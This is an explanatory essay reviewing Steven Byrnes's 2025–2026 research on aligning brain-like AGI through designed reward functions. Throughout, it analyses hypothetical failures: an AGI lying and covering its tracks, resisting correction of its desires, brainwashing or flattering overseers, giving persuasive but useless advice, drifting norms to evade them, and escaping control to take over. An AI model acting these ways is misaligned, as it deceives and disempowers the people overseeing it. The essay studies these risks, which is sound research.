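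People have often imagined minds in computers in science fiction, so an AGI that had read enough of it might have absorbed how people feel about them. Byrnes similarly says that today's language models can discuss strange futures sensibly because people have already written about so many of them. But he says some situations will be new to everyone, as today's world would be to an ancient Egyptian.

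Byrnes returned to the problem in two 2025 posts, which the review groups under Thrust D, on continuous learning and concept extrapolation. One appears to be a post on the "sharp left turn", the idea that an AI's abilities could grow so quickly that methods for keeping it safe stop working. The other appears to be *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, from August, in which he considers what an AGI might do when its planted concept no longer gives a clear answer. It might form a preference more or less at random. It might dislike every option and do nothing until other AIs outcompete it. Or it might replace the confused concept with new ones that have no valence, and end up not caring about people at all.

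He thinks people underestimate this danger because they overlook how much their own moral instincts help them apply the concept of "human flourishing" to new cases. The phrase is partly another way of saying "good", so when you ask yourself whether some strange future would count as flourishing, you imagine it from several angles and notice how you feel about it. That uses all your moral instincts, and it makes the concept seem easy to extend. An AGI that had learned the concept without having the instincts would have only its associations to guide it.

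A commenter doubted that the difference is so large, because Claude Opus, a language model, can already reason about unfamiliar cases using moral intuitions it got elsewhere, perhaps from human writing and its later training. Byrnes thought about this for several days, then said he might have been "kinda wrong" about the illusion. In the review he calls both Thrust D posts meaningful progress, but isn't sure he still agrees with everything in the later one. He doesn't say which parts he doubts, though the illusion is an obvious candidate.

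If it was a mistake, Plan Type 1 looks somewhat better, since an AGI might learn to extend human concepts much as people do. But the AGI would still have to want to extend them that way. It can understand what people would say about life in a computer and still act on the associations that its programmers gave a high valence.

Another hope is to find a concept that isn't vague. Byrnes associates this idea with Jeremy Gillen, another alignment researcher, and thinks it isn't obviously doomed. The concept would have to stay clear in any future the AGI could bring about, be safe for a powerful AGI to pursue single-mindedly, and be useful enough to help society survive other people's dangerous AGIs. As of August 2025, Byrnes knew of no such concept.

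In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (May 2026), Byrnes tried to define manipulation precisely enough for an AGI to avoid it. One definition compares what a person wants after talking to the AI with what they would have wanted if the AI had done nothing. Byrnes objected that telling somebody a plain fact can change what they want, although he later said he might have overstated this. Another approach is to build an AI that doesn't care what the person ends up wanting. But he expects people will need AGIs that can explain difficult new ideas, and he doesn't think an AI can do that without caring whether the person understands. He currently guesses that no definition is precise enough to help him.

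### What a few kind people prove

Plan Type 2 is to give the AI a reward function based on human social instincts. Byrnes's main reason for hope, as in 2022, is that at least a few people turn out wise and kind, so a plan like this could work in principle. He finds it unnerving that Plan Type 1 has no such precedent.

The argument shows that social instincts and kindness can go together in a very capable learner, but not how often they do. One commenter on the August post thought that at least 1–5% of people would keep accepting an all-powerful being's offers to harm distant aliens in exchange for personal benefits, and was even more pessimistic about what people would do for unlimited power. Byrnes agreed, and said he uses human kindness to show that this combination is possible, not that it is common.

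But AGI developers will need to know how many people would stay kind with unlimited power. If only one in twenty would, then developers who copied the drives of a randomly chosen person would have a 5% chance of getting a kind AGI, assuming everything else about human life carried over. To do better, they would have to know how the kind people differ from the rest. Byrnes has some grounds for thinking that the difference is partly innate. He points out that identical twins raised by different families in the same country have personalities about as similar as those of twins raised together. But genes affect much more than innate drives. He also expects that an identical twin of Nelson Mandela who had spent his life among the Yanomami, an Amazonian people, would have had quite different goals.

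There are few examples of people with anything like an AGI's power. Byrnes asked a chatbot for exceptions to the rule that absolute power corrupts absolutely, and its suggestions included Marcus Aurelius, Ashoka and Mandela. He admits he doesn't know much about them. Even if all three deserve their reputations, they depended on soldiers, officials and allies who could have turned against them, and a superintelligent AGI might not depend on anyone in that way.

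Another commenter argued that much of morality comes from culture and reasoning rather than instinct, citing the long acceptance of slavery among other examples. Byrnes answered that people absorb culture because their innate drives make them want to. He added that every moral movement appeals to some feeling people already have, which is why nobody campaigns about whether trees have an even number of leaves. Both could be right, since instincts may limit what people can come to care about while culture determines much of what they do care about. If so, an AGI would need good people to learn from as well as good instincts.

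In a footnote, Byrnes argues more starkly that if humans can develop a system that leads to a good future, then sufficiently human-like AGIs presumably can too, and if humans can't, we are doomed anyway. But humans would develop such a system together over generations, correcting one another's mistakes, so the comparison works best for a society of AGIs. Byrnes expects a single superintelligence to end up in control, so he can't assume that one AGI with human-like drives would do as well as a society of people.

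### One spectrum with two bad ends

Partway through 2025, Byrnes realised that the two plans are closer than he had thought. He explains why in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, which starts from two kinds of learning that he thinks continue throughout life. If somebody tells you that Kampala is the capital of Uganda, you learn a fact but want the same things as before, whereas trying a new activity and enjoying it gives you a new desire. In a brain-like AGI, the second kind of learning sculpts desires to fit the reward function.

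An over-sculpted AGI that is rewarded when humans praise it might kidnap people's families to make them praise it. One remedy is to stop the second kind of learning at some point and leave the AGI with the desires it has. This creates the danger of under-sculpting, where nothing corrects those desires when they turn out to be wrong for a new situation.

Stopping all such learning after a fixed time wouldn't help, because an AGI may learn the wrong desire first. Byrnes is fairly sure that an AGI would learn not to get caught misleading people before it learned to value honesty. He thinks the programmers would have to block some changes in desire and allow others.

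The mediocre plan does this with the planted desire. The AGI can acquire other desires, but its programmers prevent "human flourishing" from fading and any other desire from becoming as strong. Byrnes places this plan at the extreme under-sculpted end of the spectrum. An AGI whose desires always follow an ordinary reward function would be at the other end. Plan Type 2 falls in between, because human compassion is only partly under-sculpted.

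In a discussion under the 2023 post, a commenter described a child who loves sweets, eats too many, feels sick and develops better taste. Byrnes explained that the child's brainstem had sent a penalty, which changed what the child wanted. His under-sculpting plan deliberately left out almost all such corrections, because an AGI chooses its actions using the desires it has at the time. If it came to regret releasing a plague, the harm would already have been done.

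An AGI might also block changes to its own desires. Byrnes compares it to someone leading a long disarmament campaign who turns down a drug that would make him blissfully content with the world as it is, because he would then stop campaigning. Such an AGI would protect whatever desire the programmers had planted, which would help Plan Type 1 if the desire was good. If it was bad, the AGI might resist any attempt to correct it.

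Byrnes sees the plans as points on one spectrum, but in the 2025 review he writes that he thinks "the whole spectrum stinks". Moving away from one end reduces the danger there and increases the danger at the other. A commenter on the August post added that the name misleadingly suggests a happy medium, since an AGI could have both problems at once. Some of its desires could exploit mistakes in the reward function while others failed to adapt to new situations.

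He is also unsure how bad the failures at the under-sculpted end would be. Some researchers expect extinction, as they do at the other end. Others expect an AGI that makes philosophical mistakes or creates a future that is good but much worse than it could have been. Byrnes leans towards the first group, partly because he thinks most common-sense ideas of what is good rest on confused concepts that a better understanding of the world would destroy. He admits he has no crisp argument for this.

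### The verdict and the plan for 2026

In December 2025, Byrnes judged that both plans have severe problems, which might or might not be solvable, and said he had no better ideas. He called both plans a "hacky mess". His main concern about Plan Type 1 was that it clashes with continuous learning and concept extrapolation. His main concern about Plan Type 2 was that human social instincts may have good effects only in an agent that runs at human speed in a human society with some balance of power. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (July 2026) returns to this concern. He thinks Plan Type 2 is probably better if AGIs turn out to be conscious, or to replace us, but he isn't sure.

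In 2026, as in 2025, Byrnes planned to try to solve the alignment problem for brain-like AGI or prove that no solution exists, or at least make progress towards one or the other. A solution would include pseudocode for reward functions and training environments. He would also have to work out which parts developers could test in advance, and how, and fit everything into a larger strategy that was sensible and ethical. His next steps were to work out what an AGI with something like human social instincts would do, and to keep working on concept extrapolation, if necessary by going back to basic questions about what morality is.

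A proof that no solution exists would be valuable, because it would give everyone a strong reason not to build a brain-like AGI. But Byrnes doesn't say what such a proof would look like. He could show that one reward function after another fails, as he did with the definitions of manipulation, and still not know whether the next one would work. To prove that none can, he would need a general argument that covers every possible reward function.

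## 2026: applying human social drives to AGI

At the end of 2025, Byrnes didn't know what would happen if somebody built an AGI with something like human social instincts. He spent about four months of 2026 working directly on that question, and on 8 July he published most of his conclusions in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*. He calls the post an interconnected mess of ideas, but it does arrive at a favourite plan. He says he hates this plan and expects it to fail, but that the others he can think of seem even worse.

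Byrnes hadn't posted a 2026 review by 4 December (he posted the 2025 one on 11 December), so the July notes are the best evidence of how his plan for the year went. He also wrote two shorter posts from the same work, one in March about AIs that act on imagined approval and one in May about manipulation.

### The request he imagines

In the July notes, Byrnes imagines that somebody has worked out how the cortex produces human intelligence and asks him what reward function, training and tests to use. Their AGI already works in the laboratory, but it is ruthless, lying and covering its tracks whenever that helps it get what it wants. The programmers know this but can't fix it. AGI turns out to need so little computing power that other groups will build their own within a year or two, perhaps within months, and it is too late to organise a global pause. Byrnes thinks this situation would probably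 end in human extinction, and he is looking for plans that are merely "doomed" instead of "super-doomed".

These assumptions rule out many plans. If one company safely uses its AGI to cure cancer, another may still release a dangerous one soon afterwards, so Byrnes doesn't count the cure as progress on his problem. He wants an AGI that, within months, helps protect the world from other people's AGIs. Someone who expects slower progress, or a workable treaty, could reasonably accept plans he rejects.

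### Why sympathy isn't enough

Byrnes would start with Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward, and leave out the two rewards that respond to enemies. The obvious way to do this is to fix the friend-or-enemy setting at "friend". He thinks an AGI without spite could still oppose bullies out of sympathy for their victims. But his circuit detects other people's feelings by briefly simulating them, and an AGI that lacked a major human emotion might simulate people badly. It might therefore need a little spite, perhaps only during training.

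Sympathy Reward makes an agent want people to feel more pleasure and less displeasure. A superintelligence that wanted nothing else might strap everybody to tables and put them on heroin drips. Or it might kill everyone and fill the universe with "hedonium", hypothetical matter arranged to feel as much pleasure as possible. Byrnes doesn't think this would be the worst possible future, but he wants people who like normal life to be able to keep it, and people who want to move their minds into computers to be able to do that.

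He hopes Approval Reward would hold the AGI back. If you take pride in respecting your friends' wishes, you won't drug a friend against her will, even if it would make her very happy. An AGI with similar pride would care about being honest and considerate now, as well as about how the future turns out. Byrnes finds the effects of Approval Reward harder to predict than those of Sympathy Reward, and their combined effects harder still.

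He also considered whether programmers could leave out pride and give a ruthless AGI a harmless goal instead. Suppose it only wants them to be pleased with its answers, and they ask it how to align a superintelligence. If it wants them to be pleased today, it will give them the most convincing plan it can write, whether or not the plan works. A bad plan could convince them, since alignment researchers disagree so much that some must already believe in plans that don't work. If the AGI wants them to be pleased in the long run, it has a reason to take over the world and brainwash them.

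Byrnes then asks what could go wrong if programmers simply copied both rewards into a powerful AGI. He has spent the most time on three possibilities. The AGI might care about the wrong beings, it might behave well only while others could punish it, or its desire for a particular future might gradually overcome its virtues.

### Whom the AGI would care about

In 2022, Byrnes worried that an AGI might feel compassion for teddy bears, or none for people, and suggested that programmers could choose what triggered its social reactions. He now emphasises that people keep changing their minds about who deserves sympathy. Somebody who thinks of bees as little machines may start caring about them after reading a blog post or noticing that their friends care. People can also stop caring. They constantly decide, mostly without noticing, whether to empathise with somebody or shut them out, and they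 tend to choose whichever feels better.

If an AGI worked like this, programmers could choose every training example well and still not know whom it would care about ten years later. A commenter on the notes pointed out that its concern might also fade with distance instead of stopping at a boundary. An AGI built for national security, for example, might care a lot about its own country's citizens and very little about people far away or with a different ideology.

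Byrnes leans towards making an AGI care specifically about people, not animals. He expects that it would treat animals well anyway, because most people want that when it requires no sacrifice from them. But kindness to animals often does require sacrifice, which is one reason people farm them by the billion. His suggestion would be good for animals only if the AGI made the sacrifice much smaller, or if people came to value kindness to animals more.

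### Good conduct when nobody can enforce it

Byrnes has been thinking about the second possibility since at least 2022. On that year's review, a commenter asked how likely a random person would be to use superhuman powers well. They worried that people behave decently mainly because they fear punishment. If so, human instincts would be a poor model for an AGI, since it would be hard to convince an almost all-powerful being that it would suffer for misbehaving.

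Byrnes had no strong opinion at the time. He quoted the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had said in 2018 that he would be more or less happy for certain people he knew to have "the keys to the universe". Byrnes had shown this quotation to many people. Some thought it was obviously right and others thought Yudkowsky wasn't cynical enough. Byrnes added that leaving out envy and the drive for status should help somewhat.

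By December 2025, a version of this worry was probably his biggest concern about Plan Type 2. In *My AGI safety research—2025 review, ’26 plans*, he wrote that the agent might need a balance of power for as long as it ran, not just during training. That would make the problem much harder, because programmers might be able to raise an AGI among equals but probably couldn't keep a superintelligence among equals forever.

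Byrnes had gone back and forth on the problem for a long time, and in July 2026 he wrote it up as an argument between an imaginary pessimist and an imaginary optimist.

The pessimist's first example is people's desire for prestige. A superintelligence that wanted people's admiration could brainwash them into being fans, then alter their brains so that they could adore it more than anyone has ever adored anything. The second example is Byrnes's own honesty. When Byrnes is tempted to lie, he imagines getting caught and feeling ashamed, which deters him because there is always some chance he will be. A superintelligence could think of lies that nobody would ever discover, so imagining getting caught would not deter it.

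The optimist answers that people are also motivated by pride, using an argument Byrnes made in March in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*. Suppose Alex greatly admires Hugh, who values honesty, and has come to take pride in being honest himself. Alex would love Hugh's approval, and could get it by tricking Hugh into thinking he is honest. The real Hugh would be impressed, but the Hugh in Alex's imagination knows about the trick and is appalled as soon as Alex thinks of it. The plan therefore feels bad to Alex while he is considering it, even if he is certain it would work.

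Byrnes connects this to an idea he found in a 2018 post by Abram Demski, another alignment researcher. An AI that seeks a person's approval after it acts has a reason to manipulate that person. Judging each plan by what the person would think of it now removes that reason, because people don't approve of plans to brainwash them. No supervisor could inspect the billions of plans an AGI would consider, so the AGI would need a learned substitute for the supervisor. Alex's substitute is his imagined Hugh. Paul Christiano had proposed AIs of this kind in the 2010s, along with a training method called Iterated Distillation and Amplification (IDA). Byrnes likes the idea but has never believed in the training method.

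Demski raised two difficulties, and Byrnes doesn't claim to have solved either. The substitute may come to differ from the real person. It may also have to judge plans that the real person couldn't understand, such as an experiment in future nanotechnology.

A commenter on the March post pressed the first of these, asking what would correct Alex's imagined Hugh if he started to approve of the wrong things. The commenter also suggested that some people may make the world better partly because their intelligence is limited. Programmers couldn't rely on such a limit in an AGI, because somebody else would copy the design and remove the limit.

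Byrnes replied that the post contained no alignment plan and that he didn't have one. He studies things that a few people sometimes do because they show what a brain can do, which might help him engineer something useful. This is a reasonable way to look for ideas, but it doesn't answer the commenter's point about limits. If those people are decent partly because of their limits, they aren't evidence that a mind without those limits would be decent.

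In the July dialogue, the pessimist makes a similar objection. Pride may guide people for a while, but they need real experiences of approval and disapproval to correct it. Their judgment and behavior deteriorate when they are isolated or have unchecked power over others. The optimist mentions Lee Kuan Yew, who had a lot of power in Singapore for 30 years and, in Byrnes's opinion, stayed fairly sane and humble. The optimist adds that if people do need these real experiences occasionally, programmers might find out why and build an AGI that doesn't.

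The optimist then reconsiders Byrnes's fear of getting caught lying. Byrnes has this fear even when the other person wouldn't particularly mind the lie. Yet he is hardly bothered by disagreeing with people in public when he knows it will annoy them, as long as he is confident he is right. This suggests that he is less afraid of displeasing people than of failing to be honest and correct, since he takes pride in both.

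One commenter replied that people who are confident they are right may also expect others to agree eventually, so they still have some hope of approval. Another suspected that people who seem devoted to the truth choose what to argue about by unconsciously calculating status. Byrnes disagreed. In his theory, status-seeking and pride both come from Approval Reward, and neither is a secret means to the other. He pointed out that people sometimes stand up for a principle even when they expect everyone to scorn them for it.

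Byrnes concludes that some virtuous motives can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only if they develop in a particular way. He is more hopeful than he was in December, although the evidence has hardly changed. His main new argument comes from introspection, which is weak evidence here because he has never been able to lie without any risk. Lee is also a weak example because he still depended on other people, as Mandela did.

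### How a goal could wear down a virtue

Byrnes described the third possibility in May, in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*. Suppose an AGI wants a universe full of hedonium and also wants to follow society's norms. Through its conversations with people, it might gradually shift those norms, perhaps unintentionally, until it could get the hedonium without breaking any of them.

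This is why he spent part of the spring looking for a precise definition of manipulation. He thinks he failed because the ordinary idea depends on a mistaken picture of free will, in which a person's choices have no causes. If Bob lies to you about what a button does and you press it, the action seems to come from Bob's will instead of yours. But choices do have causes, and an AGI that could predict people very well would see them as systems that respond to their circumstances. The better it understood them, the less sense it could make of whether it was interfering with their free will.

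People also tend to call influence "counsel" when they like it and "manipulation" when they don't. Byrnes gives the example of *How to Win Friends and Influence People*, which isn't sold as a book about manipulating people into liking you. An AGI that sincerely disliked manipulation could similarly change people's norms while believing it was only giving good advice.

A commenter on the May post argued that there must be a precise concept to find. Any general intelligence has to split large problems into smaller ones, and it would never finish anything if the parts working on the small problems kept overwriting one another's goals. Every working AGI must therefore have a way to prevent this. The commenter admitted that the argument was frustratingly abstract, since it doesn't identify the way.

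Byrnes replied that the human mind doesn't hand out problems to separate agents. If you are trying to dry a wool sweater before you go out, your wish to look nice stays at the back of your mind and stops you shrinking the sweater on the dryer's hottest setting. The commenter answered that people often get absorbed in a small task and forget why they started it. Byrnes agreed, but said they notice afterwards and learn from the mistake. He thought the only lesson for AI was the obvious one, that it should keep its supervisor's wishes at the back of its mind.

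Even if the commenter is right, it isn't clear that the concept would help, because the parts of one mind usually share an overall goal, and an AGI and its supervisor may not.

In the July dialogue, the optimist asks why the AGI's virtues should be short-sighted. An AGI that cared about norms could notice that it was gradually changing them and object. The pessimist answers that human culture has drifted a long way without anybody intending it. The optimist replies that nobody is in charge of human culture, whereas a single superintelligence could plan ahead. The pessimist then accuses the optimist of inconsistency, for first calling pride safe because it isn't about outcomes and then relying on it to protect the distant future.

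The optimist's best reply is that an agent can care about the story of its whole life. Being decent today and helping people towards a good future can both be part of a story it likes. The pessimist objects that these two aims will sometimes conflict, and the optimist admits that nothing guarantees the right result.

The optimist also argues that programmers could adjust the strength of Sympathy Reward. If it is too strong, the AGI pursues pleasure ruthlessly, and if it is too weak, the reward has no effect. Some range in between should do some good without overwhelming everything else. Byrnes has the pessimist more or less accept this argument, while noting that it isn't airtight.

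It is weaker than that, because the right strength may change as the AGI becomes more capable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AGI's pride subtracts 100 points for drugging somebody against her will, and that each unit of pleasure it causes adds one point. The AGI refuses to drug her if the best available drug gives her 10 units, but does it if it later invents a drug that gives her 1,000. The programmers could make each unit add only 0.05 points, so that the new drug adds 50 points and the AGI refuses again. But an ordinary kindness that gives somebody 10 units would then add only half a point, and an even better drug would bring the problem back. To avoid this, pride would have to work as something other than a fixed penalty.

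Byrnes no longer thinks the problem is impossible to solve in principle, but he still thinks it could happen in practice.

### Two routes to pride in honesty

If programmers want an AGI to take pride in honesty, they need to know how people come to take pride in anything. Byrnes describes two routes as the ends of a spectrum and illustrates them with Bob, who becomes a proud wine connoisseur.

On the "person-first" route, Bob's friends or favourite celebrities admire wine connoisseurs, and Approval Reward makes him proud to be one, just as it can make people proud of their baggy jeans. On the "desire-first" route, Bob starts out loving the taste of wine, and his pride develops from that.

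Byrnes is less sure how the desire-first route works, but he suggests two mechanisms. The first is that because wine excites Bob, he may feel excited when he meets somebody who talks about it enthusiastically, and come to admire them. Approval Reward then makes him proud to be the kind of person his new hero would like. The second is some sort of "cross-talk" between Bob's own feelings about wine and his impression of what other people feel. In 2025 Byrnes described this as people mistakenly assuming that others share their tastes. A clever AGI would soon correct such a mistake, and might then lose its pride. He now leans towards thinking that no false belief is involved, in which case the pride could last. He considers the question very important and hasn't settled it.

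In the March post, Alex learned to value honesty because he admired Hugh, which is the person-first route. By July, Byrnes doubted that this would work in an AGI. Programmers could choose whose approval the AGI wanted, but not what it learned to do to get it. Hugh would sometimes approve of things other than honesty, and because he reacts to how the AGI seems, it can learn to seem honest more easily than to be honest. It might end up with an ordinary desire for status and lie to satisfy it. Byrnes had found much the same problem in 2025 with penalising an AI for the lies its programmers detect.

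Byrnes prefers to start with an innate dislike of feeling confused and an innate delight in understanding things. These feelings alone wouldn't make an AGI honest, since any agent with a goal has a reason to avoid confusion. But by the desire-first route, they might develop into pride in being truthful and clear, and in sharing what the AGI has learned. Byrnes believes this is how he became so scrupulous about honesty, and why he has always wanted to tell people about things he thinks he has figured out.

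The step from curiosity to honesty is the weakest part of the proposal. Many people love understanding things but still keep secrets or mislead others, and an AGI might enjoy the truth without having any interest in telling it to us. Byrnes would need to explain why he developed a different temperament from theirs. He admits he may like the idea partly because it is familiar, but he also thinks many people who do good work on AGI safety have a temperament like his.

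He is also uneasy about how complicated it is. He says that if he had known a lot about algorithms and nothing about people, he would never have tried to make an AI honest by combining a reward for other people's feelings with a dislike of confusion and hoping the two would interact. When pessimistic, he finds it terrifying to rely on such a complicated mechanism in a world of new technologies and extreme power, but when optimistic, he thinks it may be one case of a simpler principle that nobody has found yet. Byrnes wonders whether programmers could produce the pride more directly, by finding the right concepts inside the AGI and intervening on them.

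### A disagreeable nerd

Byrnes's favourite plan is to use this route to build what he calls a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd AGI". It would have something like human social instincts, including a strong wish to understand the world and explain it to people. It could read every book and website but not change anything, and it would talk to people about what to do before somebody builds a dangerous superintelligence. Byrnes points out that he does this for a living, and an AGI could do it much better and perhaps a hundred times faster.

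He calls it disagreeable because it would have to keep arguing when people were wrong about something important. It would care whether you understood, notice where you were confused and look for a better explanation.

To give an AGI social instincts, programmers would first need to identify its concepts of human emotions, perhaps by letting it watch a lot of YouTube and then searching its internal model. They would also have to make sure it was thinking about people's feelings at the right moments. Videos could be enough for Sympathy Reward. For Approval Reward, real people would have to talk to the AGI and react to what it did, for example by saying "great!" when it solved a problem they had set. Byrnes notes that programmers could choose whom the AGI admired. Despite his doubts about this person-first training, he would keep some of it because the AGI needs to want to share its ideas with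 actual people.

He has often criticised plans to have AIs do alignment research, so he explains why he would accept this one. He expects people to have basically solved alignment before they build the nerd, which would work mostly on defending the world against other AGIs. It would also care whether its advice was true, not just whether people liked it.

The plan therefore depends on solving the problem Byrnes has been working on all along. His proposal describes what programmers should aim for but gives only a vague idea of how to get there. It does make the goal less demanding, because an AGI that only gives advice doesn't need a perfect idea of what a good future looks like, provided people make the decisions.

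This approach could still fail in several ways. The AGI might be wrong. Today's disagreeable nerds often must be, since they disagree with one another. If the AGI cared too little about the future, it would do a poor job, and if it cared too much, it might escape and take charge. Byrnes tentatively thinks there is a happy medium because some people seem to be in it. He told a commenter that he wouldn't want to be a benevolent dictator even if he could, because the responsibility sounds terrifying.

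People might also ignore good advice. Byrnes expects that protecting the world will require something drastic and unpalatable, and he doesn't expect people to do it just because an AGI tells them to. The AGI could first build credibility by making accurate forecasts or proving theorems. It could also be extraordinarily persuasive, but that would make it much more dangerous if its motives were wrong.

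### The alternatives

Byrnes compares the nerd with other AGIs that programmers might try to build, including one that would solve a single technical problem and otherwise leave the world alone. The difficulty is finding a problem whose solution would protect everyone from a dangerous superintelligence. Some people suggest copying a human brain into a computer. In the situation Byrnes imagines, the AGI would have to work out how to do this within a couple of years at most, perhaps by inventing tiny robots that could enter a brain and scan trillions of connections. He thinks even a superintelligence would be unlikely to manage this. If copying a brain did turn out to be a good idea, the nerd could recommend it.

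Another AGI would decide for itself how to stop dangerous AIs and then do it. Byrnes is fairly confident that it would succeed, but he also expects it to escape human control and become a dictator, and everyone would have to hope it was kind. Since it would be choosing the whole future, its idea of what is good would have to be much more accurate than the nerd's.

A third would be a helpful assistant of the kind Christiano has in mind, which helps people with whatever they were already doing. Most of those people wouldn't be trying to protect the world from superintelligence. Byrnes also thinks an assistant that wanted people's approval would flatter or brainwash them. If it modelled itself on what most people consider helpful, it would still be too agreeable, because people don't usually consider someone helpful if they refuse to drop an argument.

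A commenter on the notes proposed a fourth option, citing *Risk-Averse AIs*, a report by William MacAskill and Elliott Thornley. A risk-averse AI would prefer a small, certain payment to a gamble on ruling the world, so a company could pay it to cooperate whatever else it wanted. Byrnes replied with an example in which the AI can do one of three things:

- It can rebel, with a 50% chance of taking over and a 50% chance of getting nothing before somebody else's superintelligence destroys it.
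- It can give advice that sounds good but won't work. The company accepts the advice and pays the AI $500, and the other superintelligence destroys it later.
- It can give honest advice. If the company accepts it, the AI gets $500 and survives. If the company rejects it, the AI gets nothing and is destroyed.

Byrnes argued that an AI that cares enough about $500 not to rebel will also care enough about it to give the advice that only sounds good. And if the company has at most a 50% chance of accepting honest advice, the AI would always do better by rebelling than by being honest.

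But his example assumes that the company pays only for advice it accepts. Suppose that the AI values taking over at 1, being paid and surviving at 0.95, being paid and then destroyed at 0.8, and getting nothing at 0. Suppose also that the company has a 40% chance of accepting honest advice. These invented numbers give the following average values to the AI:

| | Company pays for accepted advice | Company pays for any advice |
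|---|---|---|
| Rebel | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Give advice that only sounds good | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Give honest advice | 0.38 | 0.86 |

If the company pays either way, honesty is the best choice, because the AI gets its money and some chance of surviving. Byrnes's example therefore doesn't show that a risk-averse AI would have to flatter people.

His other objection, which is harder to answer, is that payments matter to an AI only while people control what it can have. The commenter thought people would eventually let such AIs act by themselves, and that the AIs would then prevent disasters for their own sake. Byrnes replied that an AI that is free to act can take what it wants without any risk, so risk aversion wouldn't stop it. It might well prevent other dangerous AIs from appearing, but it would also be dangerous. The commenter conceded that Byrnes had found a flaw, but still thought the plan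 could work if people trusted these AIs enough to let them handle the problem.

### Whether an AGI's values should keep changing

Near the end of the notes, Byrnes describes two related dilemmas that he kept returning to without making progress. The "visceral reaction updating dilemma" restates the choice between over-sculpting and under-sculpting that he wrote about in August 2025. Programmers can keep training the AGI's gut reactions and risk teaching it mistakes in new situations, or stop and risk leaving it with reactions that no longer fit what it knows.

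The "value drift dilemma" is whether programmers should lock in any of the AGI's values, such as the belief that torture is bad. If they lock in none, they can't predict what the AGI will want after radical changes in technology and understanding. Locking values in prevents the AGI from improving its morals and makes it brittle when its understanding changes.

Byrnes finds all of these options unacceptable. He used to reject one plan because of one side of a dilemma, switch to another, and then reject that one because of the other side. This began to feel like an argument that alignment has no solution. He now thinks this was a mistake, because people would face the same dilemmas about their own future even if AGI were impossible.

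If he has to choose, Byrnes would mostly let the training continue and leave values open to change, as happens in human life. The nerd AGI would also put off part of the problem, because it could give advice before anybody built the strange new technologies. The rest would remain, since thinking hard enough about philosophy can change a mind's basic concepts without new technology. Beyond that, he would trust the AGI to look ahead and protect the values it cares about.

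The comparison with human life shows that the dilemmas don't prove alignment impossible, but it is not very reassuring. In the comments on the March post, Byrnes said he would generally expect technological progress to drive humanity off the rails even without AGI. An AGI that deliberately protected its values would also lock some of them in, so his answer combines the two sides more than he suggests. One commenter favoured something similar, an AI that predicts where a change to itself would lead and refuses changes that would end in torture. The commenter added that it would need decent initial values and some willingness to defer to people.

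### Back to human differences

Byrnes says what he has written is very far from a finished plan, which would list its assumptions and include a way to test each one. He planned to study personality after catching up on other tasks. Psychologists have published a great deal about how people differ, and he wanted to explain those differences with his theory that everyone has roughly the same innate drives but in different strengths.

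Byrnes had thought of this as a fun project, but came to see it as part of the alignment problem. Some people make the world's situation better and others make it worse. If programmers want an AGI that cares more about the truth than about pleasing people, they need to know how people who care more about the truth differ from everyone else. He thinks that culture matters but that genes explain a large part of the difference, and he compares genes to the settings in an AGI's source code.

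This would fill a gap in his 2022 plan to learn from human examples, because variations in the strength of each drive would show what happens when the reward function changes. In January 2025 he spent a week studying heritability, which he describes in his 2025 review as unexpectedly fruitful. But he concluded that the effects of genes on most personality traits don't simply add up, which will make it hard to infer somebody's drives from their personality.

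A commenter who had looked into the subject warned Byrnes that he might not find anything. The commenter had found little research linking personality to genes or the brain and thought Byrnes would have to start closer to scratch than he would like, but still considered it the most promising direction.

Byrnes published six more posts by the end of August 2026. Judging by their titles, most were about language models or AGI in general, and none was about personality.

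## The assumption that language models will stall short of AGI

Byrnes's research will matter most if the first AGI is brain-like. Today's best-known AIs are instead language models, which learn mainly by predicting the next word in an enormous amount of human writing. If language models reach AGI before anybody builds a brain-like one, developers may never need the reward function that Byrnes is trying to write.

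In both recent reviews he explains why he doesn't work on language models instead. He gives a "diplomatic" answer and an "undiplomatic" one.

Byrnes's diplomatic answer is that nobody has built AGI, so nobody knows for sure what kind of algorithm it will use. Safety researchers should therefore prepare for several kinds, and he thinks far too few are preparing for the brain-like kind. This argument works even for somebody who thinks brain-like AGI is unlikely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first AGI has a 20% chance of being brain-like and an 80% chance of being a language model, and that 10 people are preparing for the first possibility and 1,000 for the second. That is 2 percentage points per researcher for brain-like AGI and 0.08 for language models, so if progress were equally easy on both, an extra researcher would do about 25 times as much good working on brain-like AGI.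 Progress there is probably harder, because Byrnes has no brain-like AGI to test, while people who study language models can run experiments on them.

Byrnes expects language models to plateau before reaching AGI. In the 2024 edition of *My AGI safety research*, he guessed that researchers on broadly brain-like paths would succeed, and that everyone else would fail or gradually converge on brain-like methods. After another year of progress in language models, he still held this view in the 2025 edition, predicting that they would keep improving as tools without becoming "a new intelligent species" able to manage the world without people. In both editions, he admitted that they hadn't plateaued yet and joked, "But any day now, right?"

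Byrnes's 2024 wording allows for a language-model company reaching AGI by adding brain-like methods to its product. If that happened, he could fairly say he had predicted it, though his critics could also fairly say that a language model had become AGI.

### A high bar

Byrnes uses a demanding definition of AGI. One of his examples is an AI that writes a business plan, founds a company and grows it to a billion dollars a year in revenue, all without human help. He says that if people were like current AIs, they could do narrow parts of this, but some other intelligent being, perhaps an angel, would have to step in repeatedly to assign tasks and keep the project on track.

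A commenter called this an insane standard because hardly any humans could meet it. That is a good objection to the example, but Byrnes is comparing AIs with humanity as a whole, which invented language, science and a world economy without outside help. He wants to know whether a large group of AIs could do the same without humans.

Most AI tests can't answer that question, because somebody has already chosen the problem, described it clearly and decided what counts as success. These are some of the jobs Byrnes gives to the angels. An AI could get a perfect score on every such test and still depend on people to decide what to do next. His view is consistent with rapid gains on tests, so the most easily available evidence can do little to prove him wrong.

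### The brain in a basement

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes argues that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that nobody has discovered yet, and cites the human brain as proof that it can exist. He locates it in a large, fairly uniform learning algorithm centred on the cortex. The post's subtitle, "Brain in a box in a basement", describes the kind of project he envisions.

Byrnes expects very fast progress once somebody finds this algorithm. He thinks most of the work lies in making brain-like AI relevant at all, and that superintelligence could follow within two years. The new AI wouldn't know everything at that point, but it could work things out for itself. He also expects a single superintelligence to end up in control. Governments and safety researchers would have little time to react, and developers would have few chances to test a reward function on a weaker but similar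 system.

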